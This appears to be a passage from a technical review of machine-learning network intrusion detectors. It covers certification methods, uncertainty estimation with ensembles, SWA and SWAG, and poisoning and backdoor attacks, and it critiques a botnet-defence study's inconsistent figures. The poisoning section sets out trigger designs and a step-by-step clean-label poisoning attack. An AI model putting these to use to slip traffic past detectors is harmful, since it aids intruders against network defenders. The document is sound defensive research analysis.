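Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range that covers everything the attacker could cause. Take the LSTM unit from the earlier worked example, with a cell state of 0.8 and gates f = 0.9 and i = 0.2, and candidate content g = −0.5. Suppose the permitted changes can move f between 0.85 and 0.95, i between 0.15 and 0.25, and g between −0.6 and −0.4. The lowest possible new cell state is 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the highest is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the same ranges apply to every packet, the uncertainty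 builds up:

| Packet | Cell state, unaltered | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.43 |

If a positive state means "attack", the proof fails at the fourth packet because the range now includes negative values. The attacker may not be able to reach those values, because the calculation lets f, i and g vary separately even though all three depend on the same packet. Recurrence makes this worse because each loose range feeds into the next step. Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) developed tighter bounds for recurrent networks in *Cert-RNN*.

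Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a flow, classifies each copy and takes the majority verdict. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the noisy copies get the majority verdict, no change smaller than

```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

can overturn it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and R is a straight-line distance over all inputs together. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, R is about 0.58. (In practice the defender estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower value.)

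That radius has to cover the whole flow. With 20 packets and two alterable features in each, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 0.09 standard deviations before leaving the certified region. A patient attacker can easily exceed that by padding and delaying packets. The noise also suits traffic poorly, because adding a random fraction to a port number or a flag produces a meaningless value. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this problem by adapting the noise to the features of traffic detectors.

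A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the verdict is correct, so a false alarm on a benign flow can be certified. Both methods, as described here, assume a fixed number of inputs, so their proofs don't cover an attacker who inserts one extra packet.

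## Estimating uncertainty from several networks or averaged weights

Uncertainty estimation is cheaper than certification, but it proves nothing. The defender can only hope that wrong verdicts get high uncertainty scores.

### Why one network's probability is not enough

A detector's output probability can be a poor measure of its certainty, because training fits the weights only to the flows in the training set and doesn't control the score of a flow unlike any of them. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023) warn in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification* that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence. They say that learned detectors tend to give misleadingly high scores both to flows they misclassify and to new kinds of attack.

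In a simple network whose logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, moving a flow twice as far from the decision boundary doubles the logit. Doubling a logit of 2.2 raises the score from 90% to 98.8%, and doubling it again raises the score to 99.98%. A flow can therefore get an extreme score just because it is unusual. Each value in an LSTM's hidden state stays between −1 and 1, which limits the logit, but the limit is too high to prevent extreme scores. With 512 units and output weights that average 0.05 in absolute value, the logit can still reach 25.6.

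Correcting the probabilities after training doesn't solve the problem. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, divides every logit by a constant chosen on validation data, so that about 90% of the flows scored at 90% are attacks. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which of two flows scores higher, so a defender who sets the threshold for a target FPR gets the same alarms.

Temperature scaling also works poorly on data unlike the validation set. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on 80 distortions of their test photographs and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the worst quarter of distortions of one dataset, the gap was at least 0.288 for a plain network, 0.180 after temperature scaling, and 0.110 for a group of ten networks.

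### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. A failed login may be an employee's typing error or the first guess in a password attack. If both produce flows with the same packet sizes and pauses, more training examples won't help the detector tell them apart. An extra feature might, so the amount of aleatoric uncertainty depends on which features the detector uses.

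Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. A detector trained on floods and port scans has little basis for judging a slow theft of data, and labelled examples of such thefts would reduce this uncertainty.

The distinction matters when an expert can label only a few flows. Talpini and colleagues found that earlier work on intrusion detection chose these flows by total uncertainty. They consider this sub-optimal because it can select noisy flows that would stay just as uncertain after labelling.

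Many different settings of the weights can fit the same training data about equally well. In Bayesian statistics, the right prediction is an average over all of them:

```
p(attack | x, D) = ∫ p(attack | x, w) · p(w | D) dw
```

Here x is the flow, D is the training data, and p(w | D) is how plausible the weights w are given that data. Similar scores for x across plausible weight settings mean that the training data largely determine the score, while differing scores indicate epistemic uncertainty. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with 5.3 million weights, so practical methods average over a few settings. Deep ensembles and SWAG differ in how they find those settings.

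### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple procedure:

1. Choose a network design and a loss that is lowest, on average, when the network outputs the true probability. The usual log loss qualifies. If 70% of the flows of some kind are attacks, an output of 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and an output of 99% has an average loss of 1.39.
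2. Make five copies of the network and give each one different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, shuffled differently each time.
4. Run every new flow through all five networks and average their probabilities.
5. Measure how much the five probabilities differ.

An older way to make the networks differ is to train each one on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, and that random initialization and shuffling the data made the networks differ enough.

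They also recommended adversarial training with FGSM, changing each feature by 1% of its range, to make the probabilities vary more smoothly around the training examples. On photographs of house numbers, this training helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as they added networks.

Five networks give most of the benefit. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that ensembles kept improving up to 50 networks, but most of the gain came from the first five. Averaging can also help a detector with a strict limit on false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues report that small ensembles of the same malware model, trained from different random seeds, could raise the true positive rate by 11% or more.

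Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. As the ensemble grew, its predictions for letters became much less certain, as they should. The networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Networks in an ensemble can therefore still agree on a confident prediction when an unfamiliar input resembles a familiar class. Attackers who alter their traffic are trying to create this kind of resemblance.

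### Measuring the disagreement

Let p₁ to p_M be the probabilities from M networks and p̄ their average. For two classes, the usual measures are:

```
H(p)               = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

predictive entropy = H(p̄)
expected entropy   = [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M
mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy
variance           = [(p₁ − p̄)² + … + (p_M − p̄)²] / M
```

The entropy H is 0 when the probability is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.693 at 0.5. Predictive entropy estimates the total uncertainty, expected entropy the aleatoric part, and mutual information the epistemic part. This mutual information is between the network's weights and its verdict, whereas Hartl and colleagues measured it between a feature and the verdict.

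The table shows three cases. Each number in the first column is one network's probability that a flow is benign.

| Five networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.5, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.183 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the flow is ambiguous to every network, as with the failed login. In the second, the average is again 0.5, so the predictive entropy is the same, but four of the networks give nearly certain predictions that contradict each other. A prediction of 0.99 or 0.01 has an entropy of 0.056, so the expected entropy is (4 × 0.056 + 0.693)/5 = 0.183, and the remaining 0.51 comes from disagreement. More training data of the right kind should help in the second case but not in the first.

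In the third case, all five networks misclassify an attack flow, and every measure is as low as for an ordinary web visit. An evasion attack that transfers to every member of the ensemble produces this pattern. Mutual information measures disagreement among the particular networks the defender trained, so it reflects lack of knowledge only if that lack makes them disagree.

Variance and mutual information can also rank flows differently. If two networks give 0.49 and 0.51, the variance is 0.0001 and the mutual information is 0.0002. If they give 0.01 and 0.03, the variance is the same, but the mutual information is 0.0027, about 13 times higher. The same difference between probabilities produces higher mutual information when they are close to 0 or 1, where most benign flows and obvious attacks score.

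Another measure uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero if they are identical. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add up the divergence of each network's prediction from the average prediction. This sum equals the mutual information multiplied by the number of networks, so it ranks flows the same way.

In the botnet study, Taheri instead averages the divergence between each network and the next one in the list, so the result depends on their order. For the second case in the table, the average is 0.56 in the order shown, but 3.54 if the same five networks are listed as 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.5.

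A recurrent detector that makes a prediction after every packet also needs a rule for combining the uncertainties. Taheri describes taking the highest entropy over all time steps. This could work badly for Hartl and colleagues' detector, which is least confident at the start of a flow. The highest value would usually come from the first packets, even if the final prediction was clear.

### Averaging the weights of one network

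Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) needs only one training run but produces a single network.

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a small batch of data. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. Ordinary training lowers it until the weights settle. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, often stopped ordinary training after about 75% of the usual time. They then kept the learning rate fairly high, or let it fall and jump back up in cycles, so that the weights kept moving among good solutions. With a constant rate, they took a snapshot of the weights after every pass through the data and updated a running mean:

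```
w_SWA ← (n · w_SWA + w) / (n + 1)
```

Here w is the new snapshot and n is the number already in the mean. The snapshots tend to lie around the edge of a region of good weights, and their mean lies nearer the centre. In one experiment with a fixed learning rate throughout, individual snapshots were about 65% accurate and the averaged network 81.7%. The gain over ordinary training was smaller, at 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points on ImageNet. Averaging weights goes back to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) suggests that averaging reduces noise and might substitute for lowering the learning rate.

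The averaged network approximates an ensemble of the snapshots. Suppose a network has one weight, its snapshots are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the input is 2. The logits are 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, which give scores of 83.2%, 88.1% and 91.7%, with an average of 87.7%. The mean weight of 1.0 gives a score of 88.1%, which is close to that average, but this single score doesn't show the spread from 83.2% to 91.7%.

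SWA alone produces a single network, so there is no disagreement to measure. The expected entropy equals the predictive entropy, and the mutual information and variance are always 0. A defender can still compute the entropy of the network's output, but this has the same weakness as any single network's probability.

The method also works only for snapshots from the same training run. An LSTM computes the same output if two of its units swap places along with all their connections, so two separately trained networks can learn similar functions with their units in different positions. Averaging their weights would blend unrelated units. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) note in *Deep Ensembles* that the loss is high at the average of two such networks' weights.

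### SWAG: recording how the weights varied

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduces SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, which restores some of the spread lost by averaging weights. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to the weight snapshots, then draws any number of networks from it.

The simplest version keeps two running averages for each weight, the mean of its snapshots and the mean of their squares. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. For snapshots of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, the mean is 1.0 and the mean square is (0.64 + 1.00 + 1.44)/3 = 1.027, so the variance is 0.027 and the standard deviation 0.163. This variance is called diagonal because it ignores how different weights vary together.

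That omission can produce combinations of weights unlike any in the snapshots. Suppose a second weight has snapshots of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so that the two weights always add up to 2. If the network's output depends only on their sum, the output was the same in every snapshot. Drawing each weight separately could give 1.16 and 1.16, which add up to 2.32, and so could change the output.

The full method therefore also stores the last K deviations, which are the differences between each snapshot and the running mean at that time. For the first weight, the running means are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, so the deviations are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. For the second, they are 0, −0.1 and −0.2. Maddox and colleagues call this the low-rank part, because K deviations can describe only K directions of movement among millions of weights. They draw each new network as follows:

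```
θ̃ = θ̄ + √(v/2) ⊙ z₁ + D·z₂ / √(2(K − 1))
```

Here θ̄ is the mean of the weights, v is the diagonal variance, D is the table of stored deviations, and z₁ and z₂ are lists of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With K = 3, if the first weight's entry in z₁ is 1 and z₂ is (0, 0, −1), the first weight's new value is 1.0 + 0.115 − 0.1 = 1.015. The same z₂ moves the second weight up by 0.1, so the low-rank term doesn't change the sum of the two weights.

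The formula halves both variances because each already includes the variance of the weights. In this example, the low-rank variance is 0.025, almost the same as the diagonal variance, so adding the two without halving them would roughly double the variance. But averaging the two also weakens the correlation between the weights, from −1 in the snapshots to about −0.48 in the sampled weights.

The spread of the sampled weights is only a rough measure of how much uncertainty the data leave about them. Maddox and colleagues expect this spread to be too small in random directions, because the snapshots cover only a tiny part of the space of possible weights. The learning rate also affects the distance between snapshots, so a defender who raises it may see more disagreement among the sampled networks even with the same training data.

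Taheri describes the diagonal version of SWAG under the heading "Stochastic Weight Averaging". The heading is misleading, because any disagreement between predictions in that study must come from the sampling that SWAG adds to weight averaging.

Maddox and colleagues also tested SWAG on LSTMs that predict the next word of a text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On one collection of text, perplexity was 58.8 with an earlier averaging method, 56.7 with SWA and 56.26 with SWAG. On another, the figures were 65.6, 65.0 and 64.1. SWAG's improvements over SWA are small, and the test measured how well the LSTM predicts familiar text, not whether disagreement would reveal unfamiliar input.

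### The cost of keeping up with live traffic

Resource use at run time matters more for an intrusion detector than for most classifiers, because the detector must process every packet. The next table gives rough estimates for the LSTM of Hartl and colleagues, which has 5.3 million weights. The estimates are based on four bytes per number and 100,000 flows open at once.

| Method | Training runs | Weights in use | Work per packet | Memory for open flows |
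|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, or SWA | 1 | 21 MB | 1× | 1.2 GB |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 106 MB | 5× | 6.1 GB |
| SWAG, 5 samples | 1 | 106 MB | 5× | 6.1 GB |
| SWAG, 30 samples | 1 | 636 MB | 30× | 37 GB |

The last column applies only to recurrent networks. Each network must keep its own hidden state and cell state for every open flow. With three layers of 512 units, that is 3,072 numbers, or about 12 kilobytes per flow per network. For five networks, these states take far more memory than the weights.

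SWAG saves training time but not running time. Maddox and colleagues used 30 samples at test time, which would take six times as much computation as running an ensemble of five. During training, SWAG must also store the mean, the mean square and K deviations, each as large as the network. With K = 20, that is about 470 MB, which fits easily in ordinary computer memory. SWA adds almost no overhead to training. Networks that use batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also need their scaling statistics recomputed after SWA and for every SWAG sample.

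A defender who uses SWAG with a recurrent detector should draw the networks once and keep them, because drawing new weights for each packet would feed one network's memory into another.

On the imagined network with 10 million flows a day, an average of 20 packets per flow would mean about 2,300 packets per second. One copy of the LSTM would need roughly 12 billion multiplications per second, and five copies about 61 billion. A graphics processor can do that much arithmetic, but the detector must also handle bursts of traffic. Running the extra networks only on flows where the first network is uncertain would save computation, but the defender would have to store each flow's earlier packets, because every network has to process the flow from the beginning. The extra networks would also never check the flows on which the first network is confidently wrong.

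Sharing weights between ensemble members reduces the number that must be stored. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing method, BatchEnsemble, to the GRU. All members share one large weight matrix, and each has its own small lists of numbers that rescale the matrix's inputs and outputs. In an LSTM layer with 512 units and 512 inputs, the matrix for one gate has 524,288 weights, while each member's lists would have 2,048 numbers, about 0.4% as many. On one task with a feed-forward network, ten members needed 7,584 weights in total, compared with 46,100 for ten separate networks.

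Blørstad and colleagues also report shorter training and running times. But each member keeps its own hidden state and multiplies its own inputs by the shared matrix, so memory for open flows and the number of multiplications still grow with the number of members.

### Why separate training runs disagree more

Training can reach networks in many basins, which are regions of weights with low loss, separated by regions with higher loss. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), the members of a deep ensemble reliably end up in different basins. SWA and SWAG each stay within a single basin.

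Fort and colleagues tested whether this affects predictions. They trained convolutional networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured how much the networks' predictions differed on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the training classes.

| Source of the networks | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
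| Snapshots from one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with five main directions | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Separate runs disagreed 11 times as much as samples from the diagonal Gaussian, which is similar to the simple version of SWAG. Fort and colleagues call these figures averages, but their formula sums over networks. This doesn't affect the comparison if they used the same number of networks for each method. They did not test the full version of SWAG, which combines a diagonal part with a low-rank part. Its disagreement would probably be much closer to the last two rows than to the first.

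A likely explanation is that separate runs can learn different ways to classify the same training data. Hartl and colleagues found that many traffic features are redundant, so one detector might rely mainly on the destination port and another on packet lengths. Both would classify ordinary attacks correctly, but they would classify a flow with a harmless-looking port and suspicious packet lengths differently. Snapshots of the first detector would probably all rely on the port and make the same mistake.

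According to Fort and colleagues, the random starting weights contribute more to the variety among the networks than the order of the data does. *How Good is a Single Basin?* cites evidence against training one network part of the way, then making five copies and finishing each with the data in a different order. If the copies are made after a point early in training, the finished networks are connected by straight lines of low loss, so they are effectively in the same basin.

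More disagreement on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee better probabilities on familiar ones. Maddox and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary test images using log loss, where lower is better. One SWAG run scored 0.660, an ensemble of three ordinary networks 0.692, and an ensemble of five 0.648, so SWAG nearly matched five networks with a fifth of the training. Combining three separate SWAG runs lowered the loss to 0.618. Fort and colleagues also found that averaging across runs and sampling around each solution brought separate benefits.

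### How good the estimates are on unfamiliar data

Ovadia and colleagues compared uncertainty methods on images, text, advertising data and DNA sequences, using test data that differed more and more from the training data. Every method's estimates got worse as the difference grew. Deep ensembles were best on most measures. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come from size alone. The comparison did not include SWAG.

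Their text experiment is the most relevant to recurrent detectors. They trained small 32-unit LSTMs to sort newsgroup messages into ten topics, then tested them on messages about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Only the ensemble had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar topics. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time and repeats the prediction several times, separated familiar from unfamiliar text better than a single network did, but less well than the ensemble.

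One test used ad-click data in which about 25% of examples were positive, and replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones. The ensemble ranked examples best at most levels of randomization, but dropout gave more accurate probabilities when more than 60% of the labels were random.

Even the best method can be badly overconfident. The DNA classifiers were trained on ten kinds of bacteria, but the test data also included 60 others. Even with the ensemble, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right. No attacker caused these changes in the data, and one who searches for inputs that get confident wrong answers should do more damage.

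Newer studies give reason to be cautious about the size of an uncertainty score. Blørstad and colleagues held back extreme values of two important features from the training data and put them in the test set. On house-price data, this raised the typical error of both the deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble from about 0.10 to 0.18. The ensemble's epistemic variance rose from 0.001 to 0.386, but BatchEnsemble's rose only to 0.073. If the error and the variance cover the same test examples, the ensemble's total predicted variance was about 13 times its squared error. A similar change to a medical dataset barely affected either method's epistemic variance. A score that indicates unfamiliar data for one method or dataset may therefore not do so for another, and a defender would have to choose an uncertainty threshold for each detector separately.

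Blørstad and colleagues' recurrent version of BatchEnsemble matched or outperformed a deep ensemble at forecasting electricity production and daily temperatures. The two datasets have only 397 and 3,650 values, far fewer than network traffic datasets. Blørstad and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues, which found that BatchEnsemble was clearly worse than deep ensembles on images. They suspect that the way convolutional networks share weights makes it hard for the members to differ, but admit that this doesn't explain all of those results.

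With little training data, even the ranking of methods can be unreliable. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose several sample sizes and, for each size, trained six methods on 50 random samples of the same data. All the tasks were to predict a number. On a dataset on building energy efficiency, the probability that dropout was better than a deep ensemble fell from practically 100% with 50 training examples to 2% with 200.

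SWAG performed worst with small samples. On artificial data with 50 training examples, its average error score was 1.29, compared with 0.21 for the ensemble, even though Zhan and colleagues excluded the runs that failed to converge. With 500 examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.175 and 0.170.

Intrusion datasets have millions of flows, but some attacks are very rare. The repaired CIC-IDS-2017, for example, has only 27 flows of one web attack. Zhan and colleagues did not test classifiers or rare classes within large datasets, so their results don't transfer directly. Still, if uncertainty methods are compared on 27 flows after a single training run, another random seed could easily change the result.

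## Poisoned training data and filtering by uncertainty

A defender can use uncertainty scores to decide which training samples to discard before deploying a detector. Whether this works depends on how the attacker poisoned the data.

Some poisoning attacks just make the detector less accurate overall. In *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) poisoned three datasets of traffic from Internet-connected devices, including N-BaIoT. Swapping labels did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Poisoning affected logistic regression and a neural network most, while two kinds of tree ensemble were more robust. A defender who tested the trained detector on a few hundred trustworthy samples would notice a 40% loss of accuracy.

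The same check would not reveal a backdoor. A backdoored detector works normally on ordinary traffic but passes anything that carries a trigger, a pattern the attacker can add at will.

### Backdoors in intrusion detectors

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and their two co-authors on the LSTM study trained a feed-forward network and a random forest to treat attack flows as benign if they contained a backdoor trigger. The trigger was a change of one in the time-to-live counter of the flow's first packet. This counter normally has the same value in every packet of a flow, so in a flow of 20 packets the change raises its standard deviation from 0 to about 0.22.

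The trigger rarely occurs by accident. Only 965 of more than 2.3 million flows in CIC-IDS-2017 had a varying counter, as did 7 flows in UNSW-NB15. The backdoor worked on at least 99.8% of triggered flows, and accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed between 98.9% and 99.8%. This trigger wouldn't work on the LSTM of Hartl and colleagues because that model doesn't take the counter as input.

An attacker who can't touch the labels has a harder task. Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, studied an attacker who can only add traffic to a network and has to let the defender label it. Their attack runs as follows:

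1. Fit a decision tree to a small sample of similar traffic to find the eight features that matter most.
2. Choose values for these features near the top of the range in botnet traffic, so that adding connections is enough to reach them.
3. Find a real botnet sample close to those values, and extract the run of connections that produced it.
4. Replay those connections amid benign traffic that will end up in the training data.

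The detector learns to associate the pattern with benign traffic, and the botnet later adds the same connections to its own activity. On CTU-13, a botnet dataset, poisoning 0.1% of the training samples let up to 70% of triggered botnet samples past a tree ensemble, and poisoning 1% let 95% through. A feed-forward network was more resistant. The F1 score on ordinary traffic fell by less than 0.04 on average.

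Even smaller shares can be enough if the attacker does control the training samples. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report that 0.001% can be enough, or ten flows in a million. For password guessing, though, the trigger worked only 28% of the time at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and always at 0.005%. Total and maximum gaps between packets made especially good triggers. Hartl and colleagues' LSTM takes those gaps as input, so leaving out the time-to-live counter doesn't make it safe.

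Poisoned shares this small are a problem for any defence that discards a fixed percentage of the data. If ten of a million flows are poisoned, discarding the most suspicious 10% would delete 99,990 clean flows even if the ranking put all ten poisoned flows in that 10%.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, suggest that an attacker could get poisoned data into training by uploading a dataset to a popular hosting site or by bribing a company that labels data. The first route seems quite realistic for intrusion detection, because researchers in the field share a handful of public datasets.

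### Removing a backdoor after training

Bachl and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from their network without finding the poisoned samples. Pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean traffic, in the hope that these serve the backdoor. It failed because most neurons helped with both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. Fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data, took more computation than training a new network from scratch. Pruning worked better on the random forest, where it removed the backdoor almost entirely on UNSW-NB15, but about 30% of triggered flows still evaded detection on CIC-IDS-2017.

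Spelter and colleagues had more success with a neural network. They compared the suspect network with one trained on a small trusted sample to find the feature that carried the trigger, then deleted the neurons that reacted to the trigger and fine-tuned the rest. This cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 1% at the two highest shares of poisoned data in their table, but the rate was still 26% at a share of 0.005%. Knowing the trigger probably explains much of why they did better than Bachl and colleagues.

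Høyheim and colleagues also look for the trigger first, by grouping samples according to how much each feature contributed to the classification. Their method requires piecewise linear activation functions, so it cannot be used on an LSTM with sigmoid and tanh gates. It also needed the trigger to be reasonably common. A share of 1% was enough, but that is a thousand times the smallest share that Spelter and colleagues emphasise.

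### The access that Taheri's attack requires

Taheri's *UNBUS* study, whose two LSTM-based botnet detectors appeared earlier, tries to reduce accuracy in general. In pseudo-code, the attack has four steps:

1. Start from untrained weights and calculate the loss of every training sample.
2. Move the samples with the highest loss into a poison set.
3. Train on the remaining samples in the usual way.
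4. Train on the poison set, with an extra term in each update.

With λ as the learning rate, the two kinds of update are:

```
ordinary sample:  w ← w − λ ∇L(x, y, w)
poison sample:    w ← w − λ [∇L(x, y, w) + ∇L(w)]
```

To do this, the attacker has to read all the training data and labels, know the weights, and rewrite the training code. Someone with that much access could simply replace the finished weights, or plant a backdoor that nobody would notice. Severi and colleagues think attacks that require control of the training process are becoming obsolete in security, because companies increasingly distrust models trained by others. Bachl and colleagues describe a plausible exception, a dishonest security firm that sells a trained detector, but such a firm would have little reason to sell one that is wrong most of the time.

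It is also unclear why the attack does so much harm. The pseudo-code changes neither the features nor the labels of the poison samples, and because of the minus sign, the first term of each update makes the network better at classifying them. Extra training on hard examples is a common way to improve a classifier. The order of training might explain the harm. If the last updates all came from botnet samples that look benign and benign samples that look like botnet traffic, the network might learn the distinction backwards. But losses calculated from untrained weights wouldn't reliably pick out such samples.

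If the samples are unchanged, the defender doesn't need a filter, because retraining on all the data with untampered code should restore the original accuracy. But Taheri mentions an "attacked dataset", so the experiments may have altered the samples in a way that the pseudo-code leaves out.

### The defence and its results

Taheri's defence calculates four uncertainty measures for each training sample: entropy, mutual information, variance and a Kullback-Leibler divergence. It discards the most uncertain samples and retrains the detector on the rest.

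The pseudo-code differs from this description in the text. It repeatedly takes the sample with the highest uncertainty, adds it to a "corrected" dataset, and returns that dataset. A programmer who followed it literally would retrain the detector on the samples that the text describes as suspicious. The discrepancy is probably a mistake, but it makes the experiment hard to repeat, as does the lack of a clear rule for combining the four measures.

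The defender must also know how much of the data is poisoned. If 100 of 1,000 samples are poisoned, discarding 50 leaves at least 50 poisoned samples, and discarding 200 removes at least 100 clean ones. Taheri gives the defence the true share of poisoned samples, which a real defender wouldn't have.

The next table shows accuracy when 10% of the training data is poisoned. "Single" is the ordinary detector, and the other rows use a deep ensemble or what Taheri calls SWA.

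| Dataset | Detector | Version | No attack | Attack | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | Single | 98.56% | 28.46% | 62.54% |
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | Deep ensemble | 98.73% | 28.63% | 63.01% |
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | SWA | 98.56% | 28.37% | 62.69% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | Single | 99.02% | 30.76% | 71.94% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | Deep ensemble | 99.17% | 31.06% | 73.02% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | SWA | 98.74% | 30.79% | 71.82% |
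| IoT-23 | LSTM | Single | 98.32% | 31.03% | 73.56% |
| IoT-23 | LSTM | Deep ensemble | 98.32% | 31.18% | 73.74% |
| IoT-23 | LSTM | SWA | 98.29% | 31.03% | 73.61% |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | Single | 99.21% | 32.29% | 76.4% |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | Deep ensemble | 99.37% | 33.24% | 77.09% |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | SWA | 99.08% | 32.16% | 76.83% |

The single LSTM on N-BaIoT recovers about half of its lost accuracy, and the other three single detectors recover 60% to 66% of theirs. Taheri calls this promising, though not excellent. But a filter that found all the poisoned samples should bring accuracy back to roughly 98%, because removing a tenth of a large training set does little harm.

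The paper does not compare filtering by uncertainty with simpler responses, such as discarding a random tenth of the data or retraining on all of it. Some of the recovery may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from the filtering.

Simply reversing every verdict of the attacked detectors would work almost as well as the defence. The attacked LSTM's accuracy on N-BaIoT is 28.46%, far below the 50% that guessing would give on the balanced data Taheri describes. Reversing its verdicts would give 71.54%, nine points better than the defence. For the other three single detectors, reversal would give between 68% and 69%, which is 3 to 9 points worse than the defence. Reversal is not a practical way to defend a network, but these figures show that the attacked detectors can still tell the classes apart quite well.

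The accuracy of the ensemble and SWA detectors never differs from that of the single detector by more than about one percentage point. Taheri takes this consistency as a sign that the results are reliable, and it does suggest that they don't depend much on the random seed. But accuracy doesn't directly show whether poisoned samples had higher uncertainty than clean ones. The tables don't include the most useful figure for that, which is the share of poisoned samples that fell in the discarded tenth.

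The ensemble's accuracy under attack is, if anything, a bad sign. If five networks were each right 28.46% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right only about 14% of the time. The ensemble's actual accuracy of 28.63% suggests that its members mostly fail on the same samples and so show little disagreement.

### Metrics that contradict each other

For the unattacked LSTM on N-BaIoT, the accuracy formula implied a botnet share of 94%, not the stated 50%. Attacking the detector shouldn't change the test set, so the other rows should give the same share.

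| Dataset | Detector | Stage | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied botnet share | Accuracy if half were botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | Attack | 28.46% | 48.93% | 39.22% | 70% | 49% |
| N-BaIoT | LSTM | Defence | 62.54% | 94.96% | 63.54% | 94% | 80% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | Attack | 30.76% | 55.64% | 40.25% | 75% | 54% |
| N-BaIoT | CNN-LSTM | Defence | 71.94% | 86.01% | 78.23% | 81% | 83% |
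| IoT-23 | LSTM | Attack | 31.03% | 28.12% | 53.05% | 38% | Impossible |
| IoT-23 | LSTM | Defence | 73.56% | 86.12% | 79.25% | 79% | 83% |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | Attack | 32.29% | 29.57% | 57.79% | 38% | Impossible |
| IoT-23 | CNN-LSTM | Defence | 76.4% | 92.63% | 79.13% | 87% | 86% |

The implied share ranges from 38% to 94%, so at least some of the numbers must be wrong or not follow Taheri's definitions.

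The two impossible rows are the clearest case. With 100 botnet samples and 100 benign ones, a recall of 53.05% gives about 53 true alarms, and a precision of 28.12% then requires about 189 alarms in total. About 136 of these would have to be false alarms, but only 100 benign samples could cause them.

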